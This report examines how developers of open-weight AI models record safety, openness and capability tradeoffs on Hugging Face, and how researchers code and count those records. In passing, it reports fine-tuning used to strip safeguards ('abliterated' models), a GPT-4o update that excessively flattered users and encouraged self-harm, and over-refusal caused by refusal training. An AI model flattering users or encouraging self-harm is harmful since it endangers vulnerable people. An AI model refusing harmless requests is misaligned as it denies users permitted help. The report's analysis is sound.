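# How Developers of Open-Weight AI Models Weigh Safety, Openness and Capability in Public Records

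## What public record does an open-weight release leave?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code behind it. Releasing one leaves a public record of documents, license terms, access settings, user questions and dated changes. Because most of the deliberation happens in private, researchers have started to use this record as evidence of how developers weigh safety, openness and capability against one another.

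Much of the record is on one website, the Hugging Face Hub, where each model has a repository, a page with a version history. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, describes the Hub as the main platform worldwide for sharing open weights since 2019. The chip maker Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company behind the Hub for $12.9 billion, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), Reynolds (2026) and colleagues at the company reported in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that the Hub had more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million small hosted applications in the fall of 2026. The live counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page showed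 3,192,960 that fall.

Very few of those models are widely used. Hugging Face's summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to a summary by the financial news site 华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. A random sample of repositories will therefore mostly contain models that hardly anybody uses.

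### Weights, and what "open source" adds

A language model is a long calculation. Its architecture sets the order of the operations, and its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, used in those operations. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. With the weights and a short program to run them, a user can run the model on their own machine and train it further without asking permission. But the weights don't include a record of which texts the developer collected, which ones it discarded, or what it tried and abandoned.

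The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also asks for that account. Version 1.0 of its definition for AI requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer who cannot share the data may keep it private, but must still describe it and say where it came from.

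Some critics think this asks too little of developers. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argued that training data is a neural network's source code, since the data is what programs the network, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The Initiative answers, in the questions and answers to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from its data. Both sides agree that weights alone are not enough, and their dispute makes little practical difference for the best-known models, because Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with even the data recipe the Initiative asks for. Mozilla also gives an example of a fuller release, in which a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data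 and training code of a national model.

### Why a developer cannot take weights back

A company that serves its model over the internet keeps the model on its own computers and can change it quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI deleted the model's repository, every copy already downloaded would still work.

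The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. When a model runs as a hosted service, each request passes through the developer's servers, so staff can check who the customers are, look for misuse and close accounts. A downloaded model runs on the user's hardware and need not send anything back. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs that the user can leave out. Refusals trained into the weights take a little more work to remove. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models (trained them further on new examples) specifically to disable their safeguards, and they say that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. In autumn 2026, four of the top 30 models on Hugging Face's trending list had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names; "abliterated" is slang for a model with its refusals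 removed. One of the four was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, updated a day after the original was last updated.

Many users want the developer to lose this control. No vendor can withdraw a model that a hospital already runs on its own servers, and outside scientists can examine the model's internals. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

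A developer can't recall model weights once it has published them, so before release it has to settle whatever safety questions it intends to address. Any public record of these choices should therefore appear in documents from around the release date. With a hosted model, the developer can adjust the model after release, mostly out of public view.

### One release, from announcement to later changes

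Suppose that an invented company, Tarnwell, publishes a language model called Tarn-30B in March.

Tarnwell first announces the release in a post on its own website. Communications staff usually write such posts, and researchers and lawyers read drafts. In the post, Tarnwell gives its reasons in the words it would like others to repeat: hospitals can run the model in-house, the company believes in open science, and the model beats its rivals on four benchmarks. A researcher can learn from the post which values the company wants credit for, but it is weak evidence of what drove the decision. Tarnwell can also rewrite the post later without leaving any visible trace.

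On the same day, the research team publishes a technical report of perhaps 40 pages on architecture, training data, training methods and test results. Engineers write it for other engineers, and they often mention choices that the announcement leaves out. In Tarnwell's report, the team might mention in half a sentence that it removed some virology papers from the training data, and it might well not say how many. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often leave out how much data they filtered and how much computing power they used to filter it, which makes developers' efforts hard to compare.

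The model card is the page that most users see. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed it as a standard report to help people judge whether a model suits their purpose before they deploy it. *“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) lists the original template's nine sections, which run from model details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. On the Hub, the card is a text file named README.md. According to the documentation page *Model Cards*, it should describe the model, its intended uses and limits, its training and its test results, and it opens with labeled fields for the license, the training datasets and the base model, if the new model derives from an older one. Whoever uploads Tarn-30B, probably an engineer, writes most of this.

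Software writes some of the card too. Many programming libraries fill in fields automatically during the upload, and the Hub itself infers how a derivative model relates to its base. In September 2026 about one in seven new repositories came from client programs that identified themselves as AI agents, 凤凰网 reports, so it is getting harder to tell who or what wrote a given line. Empty fields are also hard to interpret, because publishers can leave them blank for any reason. Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, part of its online course, tells publishers that the card is optional and that they need not fill in every section. If Tarnwell leaves the section on risks blank, it may have decided to say nothing, or the engineer may not have finished the card.

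The license file, written by lawyers, accompanies the card. A publisher can pick a common license from a menu, or enter "other" and link to its own terms. Tarnwell links to its own terms, which forbid using the model to design weapons. Researchers can compare the card with the license to see which concerns the company was willing to turn into legal conditions. For example, a company may ask users in the card not to rely on the model for medical advice but leave this out of the license.

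Tarnwell also switches on gated access, which requires visitors to log in, share contact details, fill in a short form written by Tarnwell, accept the terms and, if the company wishes, wait for approval before downloading. Outsiders can see that the gate exists and read the questions on the form, but they cannot see who applied, whom the company rejected, or whether anyone read the answers. An approved user who ignores the terms can also upload a copy elsewhere, where the gate does not apply.

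After a release, anyone with an account can post in the discussion tab. Users report bugs, complain about refusals and ask about the license, among other things. The activity feed of SparkLLM, a model developer, is a fair example. One recent thread, on a compressed version of a model, is titled "Original files?", and thread 57 on the main model's page is a hackathon entry for a tool that checks financial statements. Threads like these can show what users object to and whether staff reply. They don't include complaints that users never posted, and a repository's owner can hide comments or turn the tab off.

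Finally, the repository's commits record each saved change with a date, an account name, a short message and the exact lines that changed. Suppose that in May a Tarnwell employee replaces the custom license with Apache 2.0, a permissive license with no ban on weapons work, and labels the change "Update README.md". A researcher can see to the minute when the restriction disappeared and which account removed it, but not why. Commits are the most exact part of the record, but they usually explain the least. They are also not quite permanent, since an owner can squash the history into a single entry or delete the repository.

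A communications team, a research group, an engineer, lawyers and many people outside the company have contributed to the record of Tarn-30B. When the license and the announcement conflict, the company may be undecided, or two departments may never have compared drafts.

### Safety, openness and capability

In this report, safety means using testing, safeguards or limits on use to lower the chance that a model contributes to harm. Openness means how much of a model, and of what went into making it, other people can obtain, inspect, change and share, and under what conditions. Capability means how well a model does the tasks users give it, which developers mostly report as benchmark scores. A value tradeoff is a choice that gives up some of one good to get more of another.

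Tarnwell's ban on weapons design trades openness for safety. Hardly anyone would object to the ban, but it restricts the freedom to use the system for any purpose, so the model could not count as open source even if Tarnwell published all its data. The safety benefit is uncertain because the company cannot monitor what users do.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data can make a model safer but less capable. A model trained on less virology should be less useful both to someone building a pathogen and to a virology student. Casper and colleagues describe one filter, by O'Brien and colleagues, that needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model but removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. Some filters have sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but filtering was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss. Refusal training can also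 make a model less useful by causing over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests.

The most common conflict between openness and commercial advantage is over withheld training data. Describing the data would help outsiders check a model for bias or rebuild it, and would help competitors for the same reasons. The Open Source Initiative describes developers as balancing trade secrets against calls for transparency. According to 凤凰网's account of the fall report, the developers of about half of the leading models on the Hub do not disclose even what hardware they used for training.

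Commercial advantage affects decisions about safety, openness and capability, and it often favors the same choice as the value a company states. Requiring users to request access helps a developer screen for misuse and also gives it the names of possible customers. Offering a model as a paid service before releasing the weights gives a developer time to watch for trouble, along with months of revenue. Openness can also be profitable, even though open models account for 20% of usage but only about 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else. Hugging Face's analysts see many of those models as showcases for the two companies' own chips, 华尔街见闻 reports. Nvidia may also believe in open science, but its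 repositories would look much the same whether or not it did.

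## How do researchers find values in software records?

Researchers looked for values in the public records of ordinary software before they turned to AI models. Most of their material came from issue trackers, the pages on GitHub and similar sites where users report bugs, ask for features and argue with the people who maintain a program. An issue tracker works much like the discussion tab of a model repository, and *When Models Meet Users* (2026) extends this kind of research to Hugging Face. The methods carry over fairly well, but the categories are harder to reuse.

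Nurwidyantoro, Shahin and colleagues (2021) studied 1,097 issues from three Android apps: Signal (a messenger), K-9 (an email program) and Focus (a web browser). They identified 20 value themes, of which privacy, freedom, usability and efficiency were the most common. Privacy's high rank is unsurprising because Signal and Focus both advertise it. The team suggested that an app's stated values make values more likely to come up in its discussions. The same effect is likely in model repositories, where a company that calls its model open will probably get more complaints about openness than one that doesn't.

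*Integrating human values in software development using a human values dashboard* (Nurwidyantoro, Shahin and colleagues, 2023) reused these issues and reported that only about a third of them contained any value. The dashboard is a screen that shows a development team which discussions touch on human values. *Towards a Human Values Dashboard for Software Development* (Nurwidyantoro, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier interviews in which 15 software practitioners tried a mock-up. The interviewers began with a list of 58 values, but it overwhelmed the first three people, so the rest saw only six. Practitioners knew what privacy and security meant but asked what "capable" or "wealth" had to do with software. They thought requirements documents and issue discussions were the best places to look for values, though one developer warned that a requirements document is biased because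 it usually comes from one person. The same concern applies to a model card written by a single engineer.

The third study shows how much the category list can shape a result. Krishtul, Shahin and colleagues (2022), in *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow*, read 2,000 comments from a question-and-answer site for programmers and found 315 that accused a post of violating a human value. They put 270 of the 315 under hedonism, which their scheme defines as pleasure or sensuous gratification for oneself. Most of these comments were about user experience, such as an objection that a slider would not show the right day while the user moved it. The researchers acknowledge that such complaints may be about ordinary technical requirements. Benevolence came second with 41 comments, security had 10, and power, achievement and stimulation had none. The scheme probably doesn't suit the material,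 since 86% of the findings are in a category that few programmers would recognize.

The violation rate of about 16% applies only to comments that matched a keyword search, not to Stack Overflow as a whole. In a first random batch of 300 comments, the team found only eight violations, under 3%. They then wrote a list of 21 search terms, including "moral" and "society", and drew their sample of 2,000 comments from the 10,144 that matched. Tradeoffs between safety and openness are likely to be rare in model threads too, so researchers who study them will also be tempted to filter first.

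### Schwartz's theory, and why it fits poorly here

All these studies draw on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) describes basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide the life of a person or group. The original theory has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The circle is continuous, so researchers can divide it into narrower values. Surveys of 6,059 people in ten countries supported a version with 19 values.

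Schwartz (2022) explains that two oppositions organize the circle of values. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz also argues that people are rarely conscious of their values until an action brings two of them into conflict, and that the trade-off between them then guides what they do. This suggests studying model releases by looking at the points where a developer had to choose, since a list of virtues in an announcement is easy to write.

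The ten categories are less useful, even where their names seem to fit. In this theory, "security" means the safety, harmony and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself. The questionnaires measure it partly by asking how much people care about avoiding sickness, keeping things clean and having a stable government. Suppose a company withholds weights because it fears that someone will use the model to make a pathogen. The motive is closer to universalism if its staff are worried about strangers, and closer to what Schwartz and colleagues call "face" (protecting one's prestige) if they are worried about bad publicity. Programmers use "security" in yet another sense, to mean keeping intruders out of a computer.

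"Openness to change" is a person's taste for independence and novelty, which is unrelated to whether other people can download a model's weights. A developer who has published every model under the same permissive license for years and refuses to consider anything else shows little openness to change. The nearest category to capability is achievement, but achievement means a person's success in the eyes of others, while a benchmark score describes a model.

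The shared vocabulary can also bias a study. Security and openness to change sit on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle, so a researcher who files AI safety under the first and open weights under the second has assumed a conflict before reading any threads. But the researcher is trying to find out whether safety and openness conflict in a particular release, and some developers and scientists argue that publishing weights makes models safer because outsiders can test them.

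Other studies have fitted their categories to the people they studied. *Predicting open source contributor turnover from value-related discussions* uses the core values of DWeb, a movement for a decentralized web, among them freedom and opposition to centralized social power. Its analysis of changes over time linked discussions of social power to better contributor retention, while discussions of respectfulness predicted more departures. Gao, Banyongrakkul and Cheong (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, looked for AI ethics principles in the files that tell AI coding agents how to behave. They identified 30 categories of ethical consideration, with statements clustered around accountability, transparency, privacy and reliability. Neither scheme would work unchanged for model releases, but both show that a study can start from the values its subjects argue about.

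### A codebook for three values and a tradeoff

Coding means assigning passages of text to defined categories so that researchers can count and compare them. A codebook gives the instructions. In *How heated is it?*, a study of angry GitHub threads, Ferreira, Adams and Cheng (2022) gave each code a name, a definition and at least one example. In *What Pulls the Strings?*, Sanei, Amiri and colleagues (2025) needed stricter rules to separate arguments from other remarks about usability, so that coders would not have to decide whether a post felt like an argument. They counted a statement as a claim if it took a position or gave the writer's central view, and as a premise if it offered a reason, evidence or an example, even when the conclusion was left unsaid.

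A codebook for model releases could start from the entries below. All the passages are invented and concern Tarnwell's Tarn-30B.

| Code | Definition | Mark a passage when | Invented passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Lowering the chance that the model contributes to harm | it names a harm and a test, safeguard or limit meant to make that harm less likely | "Outside testers spent two weeks trying to get phishing emails out of Tarn-30B." |
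| Openness | How much of the model, and of what went into it, others can obtain, inspect, change and share | it concerns access to weights, data, code or documentation, or permission to use them | "Why is the data-cleaning script still missing? We can't reproduce your results without it." |
| Capability | How well the model does the tasks users give it | it describes the quality of the model's answers, with or without a score | "Version 2 solves 71% of our coding tasks. Version 1 solved 64%." |
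| Tradeoff | A choice that gives up some of one value to get more of another | it identifies the choice, the gain and the loss | "We took the virology papers out of the training data. The model is worse at undergraduate biology now, and we accept that." |

Borderline cases take most of the work. *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (2026) quotes a GitHub repository whose instructions tell coding agents to build systems that are "accessible, ethical, and fair". The instructions name three values without giving any up, as does a model card that calls a model safe, open and powerful. If Tarnwell wrote, "We publish the weights so that anyone can test the model for dangerous behavior," it would be describing openness as a way to improve safety. A coder who treated every passage with two values as a tradeoff would record the opposite of what Tarnwell wrote.

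User complaints are harder to code. Someone who posts that Tarn-30B refuses to explain how vaccines work has only described a bad answer, though a coder can guess that Tarnwell's refusal training went too far. Under the rule in the table, the post counts as capability and not as a tradeoff, but a study of over-refusal might give it a separate code. Either choice is defensible as long as both coders make the same one.

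The coder should also record who is speaking. If a user accuses Tarnwell of skipping tests to beat a rival, that shows what the user thinks, but the same statement from a Tarnwell engineer would be far better evidence about the company. Another field can record whether the speaker gives a reason, following the distinction Sanei and colleagues draw between claims and premises. "We chose Apache 2.0" reports a choice without a reason, and the coder should not supply one. Stated commercial reasons need a separate code, since otherwise they would be recorded under whichever of the three values the company prefers to mention.

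### From repositories to coded passages

Researchers first choose which repositories to study, and that choice limits every later claim. *Supporting Developers in Addressing Human-centric Issues in Mobile Apps* (Khalajzadeh, Shahin and colleagues, 2022) started from 100 open-source Android apps and kept 12. Each had more than 100 issue comments, 1,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 5 million downloads, and a page in Google's app store. A similar filter makes sense on the Hub, where most models in a random sample would have empty discussion tabs. But the results would then describe popular models, whose developers may well write more carefully than others.

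GitHub lets maintainers lock a thread against further comments and pick a reason, such as "spam" or "too heated". Ferreira and colleagues chose 79 projects that had locked at least one thread as too heated, then read all 205 such threads. This is a good way to learn what heated threads contain, but it can't show how common they are across GitHub. A third of the threads contained nothing uncivil, so researchers can't treat the label as proof of incivility. Similarly, they can't treat every gated repository on the Hub as a sign of safety concerns, because companies also use gates to collect contact details.

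Next the researcher copies every saved version of the card and license, and every thread, with dates and account names. Copying everything on one day and keeping the copy is best, because owners can hide comments and squash histories. Ferreira and colleagues used only closed issues so that they would see whole discussions. For model releases, open threads matter too, because a complaint that staff never answered may stay open indefinitely.

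Researchers who collect both versions and threads can compare what people say with what they change. On Stack Overflow, people whose posts were criticized wrote 148 replies that addressed the complaint, and Krishtul and colleagues judged 105 of them receptive. Yet only 14 posts were edited in response. Nine of those edits tried to fix the problem, and the other five defended the original. A researcher who read only the replies would have greatly overestimated the criticism's effect.

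Researchers then choose a unit of analysis, the piece of text that receives a code. This choice can change how common something appears to be in the same data. Gao and colleagues found ethics-related statements in 39.4% of files but in 61.5% of repositories, because one repository can hold many files. Ferreira and colleagues found incivility in two thirds of the heated threads but in fewer than 9% of the comments.

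For model cards, a study should count each change that adds or removes a statement, rather than every saved version, because a sentence about misuse that survives thirty small edits is still one decision. It should also count text that a derivative model inherits from its base model only once across repositories, unless someone rewrote it. Discussions need two units, the comment and the thread. Researchers can label each comment for safety, openness or capability, but a tradeoff may span a whole thread, with the complaint in the first comment and the company's reason in the sixth.

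A pilot shows which rules fail before researchers spend months on them. Khalajzadeh and colleagues began with 480 of their 2,400 items, half of them app reviews and half comments from issue threads. Three analysts coded these independently, then met to merge their categories. They found relevant problems in 125 of the 240 reviews but only 60 of the 240 comments. This difference is a good reason to pilot each kind of source separately. Two analysts then labeled each of the remaining 1,920 items, working in rounds of about 200 and meeting after every round. If the two could not agree, the third read the item and they voted. The team also kept an "others" category for anything the first draft of the categories had missed.

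A study of model releases could follow the same plan with a fixed set of codes. When the team rewrites a rule because of the pilot, they have to recode the passages they coded under the old rule.

### Measuring agreement on something rare

If two people apply the same codebook to the same threads and reach different answers, the counts depend on who read the threads. The share of threads on which they agree is an obvious check, but it is nearly useless for rare categories.

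Suppose two coders each read 1,000 threads. Each marks 20 as tradeoffs, and ten of those are the same threads.

| | Second coder: tradeoff | Second coder: no tradeoff |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: tradeoff | 10 | 10 |
| First coder: no tradeoff | 10 | 970 |

The two readers agree on 980 of the 1,000 threads, or 98%. Both marked 10 threads as tradeoffs, and neither marked 970. But they agree on only 10 of the 30 threads that at least one of them marked. Nearly all their agreement comes from threads on topics like download errors, which clearly don't involve a tradeoff.

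Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two coders would reach by chance if each kept marking the same share of threads but did so at random. Both would mark a given thread with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and both would pass over it with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Expected agreement is therefore 0.9608. Kappa is the observed agreement above that level, divided by the most that was possible:

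kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the scale that software researchers commonly use, 0.49 is only moderate agreement. If the first coder had marked 20 threads and the second none, they would still have agreed on 98%, but kappa would have been zero.

Kappa also has problems when a category is rare. If both coders had marked the same 12 threads as tradeoffs instead of ten, kappa would have been 0.59, and with eight it would have been 0.39. A difference of four threads in a thousand therefore separates a respectable result from a poor one. Kappa also depends on which threads the researchers include. Dropping 900 of the threads that neither coder marked would lower agreement to 80% and kappa to about 0.38, although neither coder would have changed a decision. Each coder would still have confirmed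 half of the other's tradeoffs. A study of rare tradeoffs should report that simpler figure next to kappa, ideally with the full table.

Ferreira and colleagues had a second person recode 41 of their 205 threads and report a high average kappa, 0.85, for the reasons maintainers gave for locking threads. But kappa for individual reasons ranged from 0.64 to 1.00, and a reason that occurs in one thread out of twenty would appear only about twice among 41. A high average can include a code with weak agreement, and in a study of model releases that code would probably be the one for tradeoffs.

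Krishtul and colleagues negotiated each disagreement until everyone accepted a label. They did not calculate kappa because they considered negotiation more suitable for a scheme with many categories. Negotiation probably improves the labels, because people notice things that their colleagues missed, but it doesn't show how often independent coders using the same codebook would agree. In the main part of that study, the checkers also reviewed labels that a first analyst had entered, and accepting a label is easier than choosing one independently. It would be better to code separately, calculate agreement, and then negotiate.

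### Keywords, human readers and language models

Searching for keywords takes the least work, and anyone can repeat it exactly, but in model repositories it returns many irrelevant pages and misses relevant ones. A search for "safe" will match a huge number of pages that have nothing to do with harm, because the usual file format for weights on the Hub is called safetensors. A search for "open" will match OpenAI. A keyword search will also miss a user who writes "it won't answer anything about medicine", which contains none of the expected words. Ferreira and colleagues made better use of keywords, saving time with them but leaving each decision to a person. They searched for words such as "locking" and "heated" to find the comment in which a maintainer explained why the thread was locked, read that comment, and went through the whole thread when the search failed.

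Human readers understand context, but they are slow. Two coders who each spend five minutes on every thread would need about 170 hours in total to read 1,000 threads. If 2% of the threads contain tradeoffs, they would find about 20. In *Venturing ChatGPT's lens to explore human values in software artifacts*, Mougouei, Rafi and colleagues (2025) call manual identification labor-intensive and prone to human bias. They tried using ChatGPT instead to identify values in mobile programming interfaces.

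Earlier attempts at automation were weak. For their dashboard, Nurwidyantoro and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on the 1,097 hand-labeled issues, using mainly the words in each issue and how often they occurred. They had too few examples of each value, so the classifiers predicted only whether an issue contained any value. In an average test batch of 110 issues, the best classifier found 27 of the 37 that contained a value and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 73. Those error rates might be tolerable when a third of issues contain a value, but if a category covered 2% of threads, only about one flag in twenty would be right.

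Today's language models classify text far more accurately than that, making very large studies possible. Counts based on a good classifier can still be wrong, however. Gao and colleagues classified 40,079 files from 8,893 repositories with a language model whose output they had validated, then analyzed 702 samples by hand to see what the statements were about.

A classifier might flag 90% of the real tradeoffs (its sensitivity) and correctly pass over 97% of everything else (its specificity). If a researcher runs it on 10,000 threads, of which 200 (2%) are tradeoffs, it flags 180 of those and 3% of the other 9,800, which is 294 threads. Only 180 of the 474 flagged threads, or about 38%, are tradeoffs. If the researcher published the raw count, tradeoffs would seem more than twice as common as they are. For 90% of flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach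 about 99.8%.

The classifier is still useful if people read what it flags. At five minutes per thread, one person could check the 474 flagged threads in about 40 hours, while reading all 10,000 would take more than 800. Checking is faster if the language model has to quote the passage and identify the choice, the gain and the loss. *Toward explaining value concerns in software artifacts* takes a related approach to 1,200 Android and iOS programming interfaces, using ChatGPT and human assessors to spell out the conditions under which a value problem might arise, so that others can verify it. Researchers should also record the exact model version and prompt. Running the same model twice and comparing the answers does not replace human labels, because a model can repeat its mistakes.

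The 20 tradeoffs that the classifier missed are harder to deal with because they are among 9,526 unflagged threads. A researcher who checked 500 of those threads at random would find about one missed tradeoff, and finding one or none is not enough to estimate reliably how many remain.

If the researcher only wants to know how common tradeoffs are, there is a correction that doesn't require finding each one:

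true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 2%, which is the correct share. But the formula needs accurate error rates. If specificity were actually 96% rather than 97%, the same 474 flags would imply a true share of about 0.9%. To estimate specificity to within one percentage point, the researcher would need human labels for roughly 1,100 threads that contain no tradeoff.

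## What do model cards say about safety, and what do they omit?

Published estimates of the share of models with safety documentation range from about 2% to 75%. The lowest comes from a count of hundreds of thousands of models, most of them uploaded by individuals, and the highest from the 500 most-downloaded models. The researchers also counted different things, so both estimates can be correct. Developers of popular models usually write something about safety, but it is often too general for a user to check, and few developers report on the risks specific to publishing weights.

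### The 500 most-downloaded models

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. They use the results to argue for better documentation in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Of the 500 models, 498 (99.6%) had a card and 425 (85%) stated a license. The team found "safety-specific fields" for 376 (75.2%) and a reference to an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden or restricted uses, for 106 (21.2%).

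The team does not define what counts as a safety-specific field. A card may have qualified by containing a single word from their list of safety terms, since they also complain that safety information is often hard to find in general README text. The 75.2% figure is therefore weak evidence that three quarters of popular models have a safety section.

The 21.2% also depends on Chae and colleagues' decision to leave out Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models because neither the cards nor the license terms refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would have raised the share to about 40%. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of cards, because someone who reads only the card would not learn that the policy exists.

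The team searched the cards for words in twelve categories to see which risks developers write about. The categories were based on a list of generative AI risks from the US standards agency NIST. A card counted toward a category if it contained at least one of the category's words. The three most common categories are below, with example sentences from the card of Tarn-30B, the imaginary model from earlier.

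| Category | Cards with a match | Some of the words that count | Harmless sentence that would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | 288 | security, malware, phishing, availability, capabilities | "See our website for availability in your region." |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities | 256 | nuclear, weapon, and words starting with "chemi", "biolog" or "capabilit" | "Tarn-30B has strong coding capabilities." |
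| Harmful bias or homogenization | 183 | bias, and words starting with "discriminat" or "amplif" | "We removed the bias terms from the attention layers." |

The word "capabilities" alone puts a card in both of the top two categories. Developers routinely use it to advertise their models, so it could account for much of both totals, but Chae and colleagues do not report how many cards matched each word. It would be surprising if more developers discussed nuclear and biological weapons than bias, which has been a standard topic in model cards since the original template. Other categories have the same problem: "synthetic" counts toward obscene or abusive content, although developers often use it to describe training data, and instructions for setting up a Python environment would count toward environmental impacts.

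Even a relevant match shows only that a developer mentioned a topic. If Tarnwell wrote, "We have not tested Tarn-30B for biological risks," the card would still count toward the 256, so the figure does not measure how many developers assessed those risks.

### How 2% and 75% can both be correct

Four other teams have counted safety content on the Hub. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 repositories from October 2022, of which 32,111 had a model card, and used keywords to identify the sections of each card. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues) began with 700,072 repositories in June 2024, dropped gated models, and kept the 456,545 that seemed ready to use, for example because they had a task label or sample code. Models without a card stayed in the sample and counted as having no risk documentation.

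*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from an initial set of 2.9 million. For each model, a program tried to fill in an AI bill of materials, which is a machine-readable inventory of the model's components, data, license and documented risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined only 100 model cards but graded how thoroughly each card covered a topic.

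| Study | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, with or without a card | Text on risks, limits or biases, excluding placeholders | 2.2% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 7,092 of those models, with open data and known size | The same | 7.86% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | A safety-risk field that the program could fill | 9.76% |
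| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards | A limitations section | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models | The same | 39% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards of varied models | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models | "Safety-specific fields", undefined | 75.2% |

Part of the difference comes from the denominator. Liang and colleagues divided by the number of cards, and 17.4% of 32,111 cards is about 5,590. Those cards make up 7.5% of all 74,970 repositories, many of which had no card. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reported that only 39.62% of models on the Hub had documentation.

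Placeholder text explains more of the gap. Some programs create a card automatically and fill its risk section with "More information needed" or a stock sentence that users should be made aware of the model's risks. Chakraborti and colleagues removed such text before counting and found much less risk documentation than Liang and colleagues had, even as a share of models with cards. Placeholders may not account for the whole remaining gap, since the two teams collected their data 20 months apart and used different detection methods. But automatically generated text was already common in 2022. Liang and colleagues found that 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact appeared to come from model-building software.

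The second row of the table shows how changing only the sample affects the results. Chakraborti and colleagues applied the same test for risk documentation to the 7,092 models whose developers had published the training data and for which they could find the model's size. (Their abstract gives 7,902, apparently with two digits swapped.) In this sample, 7.86% of models had risk documentation, compared with 2.2% of all 456,545 usable models. The share with any evaluation results was also higher, at 23.19% compared with 15.9%. Individuals had contributed about 88% of the models in the larger sample, so its lower figures mostly describe hobbyists and people working alone.

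The share of model cards found to address safety depends on what counts as safety information. Erfan and colleagues found a technical-limitations field for 16.74% of the models they studied and a safety-risk field for 9.76%. A statement that a model accepts at most 1,024 tokens, for example, describes a technical limitation but not a safety risk. Their program may also have missed relevant text under unexpected headings. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documentation they reviewed, and usage information appeared under 97 of them.

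Counts of licenses also vary widely, although a license is much easier to recognize than a safety statement. According to the summary in *When Models Meet Users*, Pepe, Nardone and colleagues found a stated license for 32% of about 159,000 models, training datasets for 14% and information on bias for 18% in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* Chae and colleagues found a license for 85% of their 500.

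A few models receive nearly all downloads, so the surveys of popular models give a better idea of what most users see. The 2.2% figure is more useful for judging the habits of the people who upload models. Neither kind of survey checked whether what developers wrote about risk was accurate or sufficient.

### Developers, downloads and benchmark scores

Within the top 500, the number of safety keywords in a model card depended much more on who published the model than on how popular it was. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R-squared below 0.01). Meta and Google used many of the keywords, while Alibaba's Qwen team used few. Models from DeepSeek and Mistral, along with OpenAI's gpt-oss, appeared among both the sparsely and the extensively documented. When Chae and colleagues converted each card's text into numbers representing its content, cards from the same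 developer tended to cluster together.

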